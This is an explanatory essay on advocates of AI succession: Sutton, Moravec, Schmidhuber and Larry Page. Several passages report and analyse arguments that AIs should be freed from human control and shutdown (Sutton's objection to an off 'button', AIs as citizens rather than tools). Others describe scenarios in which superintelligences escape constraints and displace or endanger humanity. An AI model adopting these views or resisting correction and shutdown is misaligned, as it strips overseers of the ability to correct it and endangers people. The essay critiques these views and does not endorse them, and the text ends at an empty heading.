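# Richard Sutton and other advocates of AI succession: Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Larry Page and effective accelerationism

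## What AI succession means and how Sutton argues for it

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Many people outside his field know him for "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay arguing that AI methods that scale with computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on knowledge built in by people. He also criticises large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn from human writing. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he regards them as a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, an intelligence well beyond the best human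 minds in nearly every field. He expects superintelligence to come instead from agents that keep learning from their own experience. He also expects power to pass to superintelligence, and he thinks people should welcome that.

AI succession is the passing of power over the future from present-day humans to AI systems or to augmented humans, meaning people whose abilities technology (AI included) has greatly extended. The term covers futures in which humans die out, live on with little influence, or turn themselves into the successors. Sutton uses the word "succession" freely, but "successionist", for someone who thinks AI succession would be good or should be welcomed, is mostly a label that other people apply. Journalists were the ones who grouped these people together. Sigal Samuel wrote about the "AI successionists" in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026),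 with a subtitle calling for a new humanism before they win. David Price had already coined his own name, "Cheerful Apocalyptics", in an October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay that grouped Sutton with Google co-founder Larry Page. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* carries long excerpts from the essay.

### Four steps to succession

Sutton keeps the claim that succession will happen apart from the claim that it would be good. A reader should too, since someone could accept the first and dread the second. He gave the first in its most compact form in September 2025, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. It has four steps:

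1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton needs the first step because a humanity able to make decisions collectively might choose to stop. The second and third steps are forecasts about science, and he puts no dates on them. They don't depend on his criticism of language models. If LLMs did lead to superintelligence, he would have been wrong about the method, but his argument would still hold, and succession would probably come sooner. The fourth step turns a scientific prediction into a political one. Sutton told Patel it was inevitable but offered no evidence for it.

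The conclusion of Sutton's four steps is weaker than it may sound. He concludes that power will go either to AI or to augmented humans, so a world in which people enhance themselves and stay in charge would fit that conclusion. It also leaves open whether the result will be good, and he told Patel that good, less good and bad outcomes all remain possible.

Sutton made a more cautious version of the argument in January 2015, in *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides for a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. He considered whether human-level AI was bound to arrive eventually, and his answer began with "No", because humanity might destroy itself first. If it didn't, he expected economic incentives to push steadily towards human and then superhuman AI, and he doubted that anyone could forbid or control the process, with so much value at stake and so many independent actors.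 He put the probability at 90 per cent. He also gave reasons for the second and third steps that he left out ten years later. If people are biological machines, somebody will eventually reverse-engineer them. Engineers can then improve on the original, because they have materials that evolution never had and can make large jumps where evolution gets stuck.

By the time he spoke to Patel, Sutton considered all four steps "clear and sure to happen". He does not explain in the interview why he dropped the 10% doubt he had in 2015. If humanity wrecked itself, it would still produce no successors, so his 2015 version seems more defensible.

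### Why he thinks people should welcome it

Some of Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are humanistic. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, so working out how intelligence operates would be a great success for the sciences and the humanities. In remarks that the University of Alberta published, he regretted the word "artificial" and described AI more as a way of understanding humanity than of making an alternative to it. Wanting to understand intelligence is a good reason to do AI research, but it gives little support for handing over power, since people can understand AI without putting it in charge.

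Sutton's grander reason takes the point of view of the universe rather than that of humans. He divides history into four great stages. Dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and living things are now giving rise to designed entities. He thinks people should be proud of their part in that last step.

Sutton describes the latest transition as one from replicators to an age of design. He calls something a replicator if it gets copied without anyone understanding it. All plants and animals are replicators, including people, because parents can make a new intelligent being without knowing how intelligence works. The makers of a designed thing understand it, so they can change it deliberately and at a different pace from evolution. Eventually AIs might design other AIs, and copying might disappear altogether. Sutton draws a good deal on the roboticist Hans Moravec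 here, and already had the scheme on his slides in 2015. They showed a timeline from the Big Bang through the first replicators, 3.7 billion years ago, to the computers of the last 70 years, with a question mark in place of dates for AI and superintelligence.

Sutton's own research complicates this contrast. On the same slides he distinguished design from "meta-design", in which the builders supply only general principles and algorithms and leave computation and data to settle the rest. He thought meta-design wins in the long run. In his MIT lecture of May 2026, which The Tech covered, he guessed that the core of an intelligent agent might be about five pages of code. The agent would form its own concepts and set its own sub-problems. Its builders would understand the code, but that would not be enough to understand what the agent had learned, and in that respect it would be more like a child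 than a bridge. They would still understand more about how the agent works than parents understand about how a child's mind works, which may be enough of a contrast for Sutton's argument.

Showing that AI is the next stage would also not show that this is a good thing. Sutton says little to support that further step, but he repeatedly judges things by how interesting they are. In the interview with Patel he spoke of a world whose most interesting contents are replicated. He applied the same standard to people when Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. Humans are the most interesting part of the universe at present, he said, but he could imagine a time when they no longer were. If humanity really were holding the universe back from being the best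 it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". This is a conditional answer to a leading question, and Slashdot omits parts of it. Even so, it is about as plain as Sutton has been that he does not consider the survival of the human species non-negotiable.

Sutton thinks people can choose whether to count AIs as "us". They can regard AIs as offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or regard them as alien and be horrified. He admitted to Patel that this is odd, because people feel so strongly about the matter that it hardly seems like a choice. If he is right, part of the horror at succession comes from not regarding AIs as family, which people could change. But regarding them as family would not change what they do, and Patel pressed him on that.

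Sutton's last reason is that the current situation is "pretty bad". He said that how people feel about change depends a lot on how good they think things are now. In his view, humanity may be the best thing there has been so far, but its record is far from perfect. He also thinks most people have less to lose from a transfer of power than they suppose, because they already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states.

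### Decentralised cooperation and AI citizens

Sutton's political ideal, for both people and AIs, is decentralised cooperation, in which agents with different goals work together and no central authority sets their goals. He gave one of his fuller accounts of it at the National University of Singapore in June 2025. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world" and said that many calls for AI safety are really calls for centralised control. He warned that a central authority may take too much power and become authoritarian, or may obstruct everything. In either case, he argued, it relies on fear, which divides parties who could have lived together peacefully.

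Sutton sees fear of AI as the chief danger. In a speech in Shanghai that September, he said that certain organisations and people stoke this fear and benefit from it. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes the charge but gives no names, which makes it hard to assess.

Sutton proposes making AIs behave well by changing the world they live in, rather than the AIs themselves, until cooperation is the natural thing for them to do. He argued in Singapore that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate, and he expects the same of AIs. He has also applied this principle to his own work. The Openmind Research Institute, which he co-founded in 2023, gives away all its research so that no country can control it.

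Sutton's politics bear on the first of the four steps in his argument for inevitability, that humans have no unified viewpoint. He presents this as a fact in the argument, but it is also something he wants to protect. A world authority strong enough to halt AI research would make the premise false, and Sutton would oppose setting one up, so to that extent he is trying to keep his own premise true.

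Speaking with Patel, he drew a personal moral from the same ideal. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future evolve as one wishes, because other people will insist on something else and conflict will follow. He thinks people should work towards their own local goals, look after their families, and stop feeling that humans are entitled to a good position forever because they were here first. He added that any change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, which he called "a very important point". He did not explain how a change can be both voluntary and inevitable. Perhaps each person may decline to take part while the species as a whole cannot. But someone who declined would still live in a world where power had moved to AI, and it is not obvious what refusing would achieve.

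At the University of Toronto's Absolutely Interdisciplinary conference on 21 June 2023, Sutton argued for giving some AIs their freedom. He was discussing alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. According to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's summary of the session, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton found it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people live together despite having different goals, and that alignment between humans and AIs need not be more perfect than that. In some settings, he said, it might be fitting to treat AIs more as citizens than as tools. He would not extend this kind of autonomy to systems such as self-driving cars. Rifat does not report a general rule for telling the two kinds of system apart, which any law on AI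 citizenship would need.

Sutton said in Toronto that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. He had argued this more fully in his 2015 slides, under the heading of the "enslavement problem", where he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for coercion. He wrote that slavery is wrong and also fails in the long run, because whoever makes superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. This reasoning is sound for an AI that wants to do something else and is coerced. But many alignment researchers aim to build an AI that has no such conflicting desire, and that AI would not be a slave by Sutton's own definition. His other objection, about who gets to choose the goals, would still apply to it.

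Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google who shared the stage, agreed with much of this. He liked Sutton's habit of describing technology in ecological terms, but thought it conflicted with a second way of talking that treats intelligence as a place in a hierarchy of dominance. He blamed this second way of talking for much of the alarm about AI, and said history has "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said the goal of his thinking was to avoid dominance.

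The exchange raises a problem for the fourth step of Sutton's argument. If greater intelligence does not naturally bring dominance, he needs to explain why the most intelligent things would end up with the resources and the power. He could answer that power may go to the capable without anyone exterminating anyone, as it does in a market. According to Rifat, the speakers also agreed that although technological progress can look inevitable, history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. That position is much less definite than what Sutton told Patel two years later.

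### From the 2023 talks to Oak Lab

A few weeks after Toronto, in July 2023, Sutton gave a talk in Shanghai on AI succession and told his audience to prepare for it instead of resisting it. The talk brought the view to a much wider public, but he had expressed most of its ideas before. On his closing slide in Puerto Rico, he had advised sharing power, losing one's "sense of entitlement" and including AIs in one's circle of empathy. The idea of augmented humans also predates the talk. *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), gives the aim as understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence.

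In August 2024 Sutton spoke to Daniel Faggella (2024) in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode in a series on what would make a "worthy successor" to humanity. The title fits the point he later made to Patel about nuclear weapons and nation states, that people who fear losing control of the future to AI overestimate how much control they have.

Sutton's emphasis shifted in 2025. Slavery had been his main moral worry in Puerto Rico and a large one in Toronto. In the Singapore and Shanghai speeches, centralised control took its place, and he made the demand to free the AIs part of a wider case against central authority over anybody. He still raised the older theme, asking Price whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and complaining that people just assume they should be able to control AIs. He also began putting the cosmic story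 in the titles of his talks, as in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), his first large public presentation after the Turing Award. By February 2026 he had settled on a three-part lecture. In *The future of AI*, given at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) argued that AI will come to learn from experience, that its politics parallels the politics of people, and that it is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. He said people should meet that step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure", nearly the same words he had used in Shanghai.

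Sutton's timelines for AI have changed more than his philosophy. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving. A year later Sutton (2016), in *The Future of AI*, thought superintelligences "not imminent" but quite possible within the lifetimes of his audience. In Singapore in 2025 he likened AI development to a marathon and said that superintelligent agents would take several decades, and longer still if they were to design and replicate things without prompting. Human-level AI and superintelligent agents are different targets, so these estimates do not strictly conflict. But after ten years of rapid progress, most of it by methods he thinks mistaken, he did not sound as if he thought the goal was getting closer.

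In 2026 he sounded more hopeful. In July he founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that go on learning from their own experience. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that a single design for a mind, able to handle everything from small movements to long-range plans, was "within reach". Many minds would be built to that design, each learning different things, which fits his preference for decentralisation. One of the hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied, and he predicted a more exciting and interesting world for them. In 2015 he had written that conventional humans would inevitably become less important. The two statements are compatible, because humans could become less important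 without becoming irrelevant. The newer one is gentler, and he made it to investors with whom he had discussed money that same day.

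## Moravec and Schmidhuber: two earlier scientific versions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent much of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, published most of Sutton's cosmic story decades before Sutton's Shanghai talk, along with a plan for the people living through it. He made his case in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and in related articles. "Mind children" is his term for intelligent machines seen as humanity's offspring. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, made a similar forecast, but he says less than Moravec about what happens to people and more about what happens to the galaxy.

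### Genes, culture and competition

Moravec starts from the claim that people have both a biological heredity, carried by DNA, and a cultural one, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he argued that culture already makes up far more of a person than biology does, measured as information, and changes much faster.

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, explained the difference in speed. Biological evolution works by blind trial and needs a new body for every experiment. An animal that learns can run many experiments in one body. Communication lets others use the results, and foresight lets an animal reject a bad idea without trying it. Culture still depends on human bodies, but a robot that could do everything people do, including design better robots, would remove that need. At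 that point, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children*, "our DNA will find itself out of a job".

Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. Moravec (2000) argued in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that each step towards intelligent robots is likely to benefit the people who invent, make and use them, and that robots will displace humans by working better and more cheaply. He considered intelligent machines inevitable in the near term, "barring cataclysms", an exception Sutton also made in 2015 and later dropped.

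This gives Moravec a mechanism, missing from Sutton's fourth step, by which intelligence turns into resources, since firms that use robots undersell firms that don't. But competition takes place under rules, and Moravec expected voters to tax and regulate robot companies heavily. If they can do that, it is not clear why they could never slow the robots down. He was also less fatalistic at the end of *Mind Children*, where he recommended a direction as well as predicting one. He wrote that evolution is blind but people have acquired partial sight and can choose goals, and he argued for using that sight to produce minds that see further.

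### Ten trillion operations a second

Moravec's forecast is based on a calculation about the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, each indicating something like an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Computer vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce each such result, so the retina does the work of about a billion instructions a second.

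Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying the retina's by 10,000. This was a compromise, since the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. By this estimate, a humanlike computer would need to run 10 trillion instructions a second, about a million times what a desk computer could then do. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so a millionfold increase would take forty years. In *Mind Children* he therefore expected a $1,000 machine to reach the human level by 2030.

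The multiplier is a guess, but choosing 1,000 or 100,000 instead would have changed his total by a factor of ten, which is only about seven years at his growth rate. By 2000 he had raised the estimate to 100 trillion, and he still thought two or three decades would be enough, because computers had begun to improve faster. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* (1999) predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, judged the original hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026).

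Hardware needs software, and Moravec thought robotics would supply it by retracing the evolution of animals. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, laid out four generations of general-purpose robots:

| Generation | Dates | Instructions a second | Nearest animal | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1 billion | Reptile | Moving around and handling objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30 billion | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
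| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30 trillion | Human | Reasoning |

His 1991 article explains the first three generations with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot bangs its elbow every time, until the owner moves the robot or the manufacturer fixes the program. A second-generation robot bangs its elbow for a while and gradually learns to chop with the other hand. A third-generation robot has already made the dish many times in simulation, so it gets the real one right. His 1994 example of the fourth generation is a robot that hears that water is running in the bathtub, works out that the tub will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap.

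Events have not followed this order. Language models could write, program and reason while household robots still struggled with ordinary chores. Moravec, by then 77 and long silent, discussed this in a 2026 interview, which Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells for Chinese readers. He thought AI was broadly on track, but said that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s, and that the success of neural networks had surprised him. In 1989 he had compared their abilities to the conditioned learning of slugs, and two years later he listed them among the decade's fads. He correctly predicted how much computing power would matter and roughly when it would arrive, but not how people would use it. That error matters for succession because his account of what machines would want depended on how engineers would build them.

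### A retirement that robots pay for

Moravec's plan for people begins with an economic problem. Suppose robots take over farming and manufacturing while people earn their living by amusing one another. Entertainers depend on customers who work in the primary industries. The robots that replace those customers don't buy entertainment, so the money stops coming back. In the extreme case, Moravec wrote, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

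His solution was to extend the pension system. Governments would tax robot companies, pay out the proceeds as social security, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He called this the "comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". He didn't expect people to be miserable without work, since hunter-gatherers in a good location had lived rather like the idle rich.

Only people would have votes, and they would use them to control the robots. Lawmakers would require every robot company to have the law built into the part of its software that sets its goals. Anti-trust provisions would break up companies that grew too large, and "police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to suppress rogue ones.

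Moravec is much closer here to today's alignment researchers than to Sutton. He saw little reason to feel uneasy about keeping superior minds "in disenfranchised bondage", because a builder can make a robot that enjoys the role. Sutton's argument against enslaving AIs would not apply to such a robot, but his argument against central authority still would, because Moravec's pensioners depend on a central authority.

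The plan also requires voters to stay in charge of companies far cleverer than they are. Moravec conceded that robots might interpret their laws creatively, and that accidents or human malice could produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence. He proposed a period of tuning and more enforcement by other robots. That might work against a single rogue, but it would do little if all the machines drifted away from their laws together.

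### Leaving the body, and leaving Earth

People who did not want to retire could join the machines by uploading, or transferring their minds from their brains to a computer. In Moravec's best-known version, a robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans the top layer of brain tissue and writes a program that simulates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the real tissue and the simulation. Once switching makes no noticeable difference, the surgeon connects the simulation permanently, removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer, without having lost its train of thought.

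Moravec makes the procedure so gradual to persuade the reader that there is no moment at which the patient dies. But it shows only that the patient would not notice dying, since a good enough simulation would report feeling fine whether or not the patient had died. Copying makes the problem worse. Moravec happily accepted that the program could run in two machines at once, but then two people would have an equal claim to be the patient.

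Moravec did not expect uploaded people to stay themselves for long. They would speed up their thinking, put off boredom, enlarge their memories and start trading memories with others. In the long run, he wrote, "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". This makes uploading less appealing as a way to survive succession. Moravec no longer wants to be uploaded himself. According to Huxiu, he said in 2026 that it sounded rather uncomfortable and painful.

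Others still hold this view. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would have to think about biological reproduction. The account of his remark is one unnamed guest's paraphrase.

Under Moravec's 1994 plan, anyone who wanted to become a robot, or to enhance themselves beyond broad human limits, would have to leave Earth. They would give up their legal status as humans, their pensions, their votes and police protection, and receive enough money to set up a home in space. There they would live alongside robot companies whose parent firms on Earth had failed. Moravec called both groups "Exes". The companies' built-in laws would gradually lose force because no human voters would be there to maintain them. Exes would compete, and one that failed to keep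 up with its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning others would take its matter, energy and useful thoughts. He added that this might be a routine fate for humans who waited too long to leave Earth.

Moravec did not expect this retirement to be permanent. In his 2000 paper he expected "tame" superintelligences to look after people "for a while", but thought the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human constraints. He thought people should give their mind children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He had earlier described a more comfortable future, with Earth as a nature preserve subsidised from space. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) reported from *Robot* that people might end up like animals in such a preserve, or like pets. Either outcome would depend on the goodwill of the machines outside.

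### Why mind children would take after their parents

Moravec expected that goodwill mainly because of the machines' upbringing. He wrote in 1991 that intelligent machines are "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". His economics gives this some support, because robot companies would depend on human customers and would fail if they stopped pleasing them. But a company can please its customers without sharing their goals. The incentive also lasts only as long as the customers have money, and in Moravec's scheme their money comes from taxing the companies.

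His second reason was engineering. In his designs, powerful reasoning modules make the plans, while much simpler modules determine which outcomes are good or bad. Builders could therefore choose a robot's motives and write them down. By 2026 he had given this up. Huxiu reports that he had once expected people to decide every detail of the machines' motivation, but that neural networks develop their own structure from data and do not allow such control. He doubted that restraining them would work very well, because they already get around restrictions. He still concluded that people would have to make way for them, even though he had lost one of his main reasons for expecting a safe retirement.

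Moravec expected reputation to keep the Exes in space honest, because long-lived minds that could remember billions of others would find it easy to avoid cheats. This is a decent argument about how superintelligences would treat trading partners, but it hardly applies to retired humans with nothing to sell. He also expected natural selection to shape these minds' deepest principles, so whatever values they inherited would survive only if they were useful.

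An analogy with children underlies all of this. According to Elon University's archive of predictions, Moravec told Wired in 1995 that robots "will be a continuation of us", and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, whereas robots that displaced humanity would be the cause of its disappearance.

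The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the objection more bluntly in a debate in Germany, saying that Moravec was in effect talking about genocide. Moravec recalled in 2026 thinking that no species lasts for ever. Sutton gave Price much the same answer. That is true, but no person lasts for ever either, and nobody thinks this makes killing acceptable.

### What Sutton took from Moravec

Sutton's 2023 talk on succession very probably drew on the closing passage of Moravec's 2000 paper. Moravec wrote there that "we can probably arrange for a comfortable retirement before we fade away", and that this would take advance planning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the talk in issue 340 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. According to Clark, Sutton thought that humanity could probably have a "comfortable retirement" if people planned the handover carefully. Both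 the phrase and the condition appear in Moravec's passage. Clark does not mention Moravec, however, so it is unclear from his summary whether Sutton quoted the passage or paraphrased it.

Clark's version also stops before the part about fading away, which changes the meaning from retirement before extinction to retirement followed by ordinary life on a well-funded planet.

Moravec could say who would pay for the retirement and how people would make them pay. Sutton's politics rule out that kind of control, so if Sutton adopted the idea, retired humans would have to rely on AIs choosing to cooperate with them.

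### Schmidhuber and the resources of space

Schmidhuber helped to develop long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google added to Android's speech recognition in 2015. He was then a director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He sees this as the natural next step for mankind and a way to help the universe take "its next great step toward a higher level of complexity". Humans would no longer be the summit of creation, and he was not sure they should want to be.

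Like Sutton's stages of the universe, the description may be right, but it doesn't show that anyone should be glad about what it describes. Complexity is an odd thing to value for its own sake, since a world war is more complex than a quiet afternoon.

Schmidhuber also shares Sutton's belief that intelligence is fundamentally simple. He told BCG, the consulting firm, that the essence of intelligence might fit into ten lines of pseudocode, a rough outline of a program, while Sutton guessed five pages. If either is right, the discovery would be hard to keep secret, which helps the case for inevitability.

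Schmidhuber calculated his timetable much as Moravec did, but with connections instead of instructions. He told BCG that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941, and that the human cortex had about 100,000 times as many connections as the artificial networks of the day. At that rate, computing would become 100,000 times cheaper in 25 years, so he expected networks with as many connections as the cortex, at the same price, by 2041. He thought faster hardware would bring many superhuman results even without better algorithms.

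After that, he expects AIs to leave Earth. Most matter and energy lie outside the thin layer of the planet where life exists, and Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Machines can also survive in space far more easily than people can. Schmidhuber thinks they will eventually settle the whole Milky Way, though his estimate of how long this will take has varied from hundreds of thousands to millions of years. The difference depends mostly on how fast the machines travel. The galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so machines averaging a third of the speed of light would need about 300,000 years to cross it, and machines averaging a twentieth would need two million.

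The abundant resources in space give AIs a reason to go there, but not to leave Earth alone. They would start out on Earth, with its mines, factories and power stations nearby. Later, if they collected enough of the Sun's light in space, they could freeze the planet.

### Ants

When BCG asked whether superintelligence might be dangerous, Schmidhuber answered that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they can work or compete with them. He gave the examples of politicians, who are interested in other politicians, and frogs, who are interested in other frogs. He concluded that superintelligent AIs will be interested in other superintelligent AIs. He also argued that people are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them all, and that ants still far outnumber people.

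The comparison with ants gives some reason to doubt that AIs would hunt people down. But people often destroy ant colonies, usually without noticing, when they build a road or plough a field. Ants survive as a group because they are tiny, breed quickly and can live almost anywhere, whereas humans are large, breed slowly and need farmland, fresh water and a stable climate. And if AIs compete mainly with one another, as Schmidhuber's argument implies, people could easily be harmed in the process.

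### Curiosity

Schmidhuber also offers a nearly opposite reassurance. He expects advanced AIs to be curious, as scientists are, and so to want to study life and protect it. The two reassurances can both hold if most AIs ignore people while a few find them fascinating. People's safety would then depend on those few being able to restrain the rest.

He has a technical reason for expecting curiosity. An agent that learns from its own experience has to choose what to experience next, and he thinks it needs an internal reward for choosing well. In papers such as *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010), he proposed rewarding it for getting better at compressing what it has observed. To compress data is to store it in fewer bits by finding a pattern in it. In its simplest form, the reward is

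$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $p_t$ is its compression program before the latest learning step, and $p_{t+1}$ is the program afterwards. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that program $p$ needs to store history $h$. The reward is the number of bits the agent has just saved by learning.

Suppose a robot watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and records whether it is on or off each second. At first it sees no pattern, so it stores 1,000 bits. Then it notices that the lamp alternates, and it replaces the record with a rule of, say, 20 bits. Its reward is the 980 bits saved. If it keeps watching, the rule already predicts everything, so the reward drops to about zero and the robot gets bored. A lamp controlled by coin tosses would also bore it, because there is no pattern to learn and the record would still take about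 1,000 bits. Under this theory, agents therefore seek out things that they don't yet understand but can learn to understand.

Living things fit that description very well, and this is the best part of Schmidhuber's case. Life is full of patterns that would take a long time to learn, and an extinct species produces no new data. A curious agent would therefore have a reason not to destroy something it had barely begun to study.

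But the formula rewards learning about a thing, so the thing's survival matters only while it helps the agent learn. Once the agent understands life well enough, the reward runs out. Schmidhuber has accepted this limit, saying that AIs will be fascinated by life at least as long as they do not fully understand it. Curiosity can also be dangerous while it lasts. John James Audubon was very interested in birds and shot many of the ones he painted. Experiments on people could be highly informative but terrible for the people, and the formula does not penalize their suffering.

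An agent may also prefer a record to the original. Moravec imagined copying the information in living things into data banks, where he thought it might be safer than in nature. A curious AI might agree, and then use the land for something it valued more. If it wanted living specimens, it could keep a small, varied population and have plenty to study without looking after eight billion people.

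## Larry Page's reported remark and effective accelerationism

Moravec and Schmidhuber explained their own views at length. The evidence for the views of Larry Page, who was still Google's chief executive in 2015, comes mostly from other people's accounts of an argument he had at a party with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

### The argument at Musk's party

The best account comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference where Sutton showed his slides. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) dates the argument to 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. Tegmark had dinner with Page that evening and then watched the argument, which drew a crowd and went on into the small hours. Page maintained that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the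 outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them. He thought life should spread through the Galaxy and could only do so in digital form. His main worries were that paranoia about AI would delay all this or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist".

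This is very close to Sutton's argument, and Tegmark calls Page, Sutton and Moravec "digital utopians". But Tegmark summarises Page and hardly quotes him, so the phrasing that later writers attribute to Page is mostly Tegmark's.

*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In this version Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light, Page thinks this is sentimental nonsense, and Musk admits to being "pro-human". The date affects which of Musk's later actions the argument could help explain. An argument in 2013 would have come just before he tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, a London AI laboratory,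 and one in 2015 just before he helped to found OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Musk and Page often argued about AI late at night, so they could have had this argument more than once, but 2015 is the safer date because Tegmark was there and gives a specific day.

In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) also give the date as 2015. They interviewed more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. They add that Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines eventually, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. These predictions differ, since a merger would carry something human into the future but a competition might not, especially for anyone who declined to merge.

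Musk has told the story many times, and *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) collects some of his versions from that year. Musk told CNBC that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger, and told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible. He also told Carlson that Page neglected safety, but qualified this as "at least my perception".

Musk told the story under oath on 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as testifying that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives".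 This is the harshest version of Page's remarks, and nothing like it appears in the accounts by Tegmark, Isaacson and the New York Times reporters. Tegmark was present and has spent years warning people about AI, so it would be strange for him to omit it.

Musk stood to gain from the story. He was seeking more than $150 billion on the grounds that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, and the claim that he founded the company to protect humanity from Google helped his case. He also ran a competitor, xAI. The jury rejected his suit in May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but it did not need to decide what Page had said eleven years earlier. Tegmark also had a tie to Musk, who made a large donation to Tegmark's institute, according to SuperSummary's study guide *Life 3.0*. Still, Tegmark wrote warmly about Page, and he published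 before Musk fell out with OpenAI.

Page has not given his side. He did not respond to the Wall Street Journal for David Price's 2025 essay, and he had not commented when *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* covered the testimony. If anything, his public remarks about humanity's survival suggest the opposite view. Thier quotes him telling the interviewer Charlie Rose in 2014 that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". But he was complimenting a friend's rocket company, and he could have wanted both a backup for humanity and a digital successor to it.

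Page defended digital life as the next step in evolution, wanted digital minds to be left free, and called Musk a speciesist. He probably also made the predictions about merging and competition, though this depends on the Times's reporting. Only Musk says that Page would accept human extinction, which isn't enough to establish that Page held that view. Sutton gave a similar answer to a similar question, but he was speaking to a journalist who could quote him.

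### What the charge of speciesism needs

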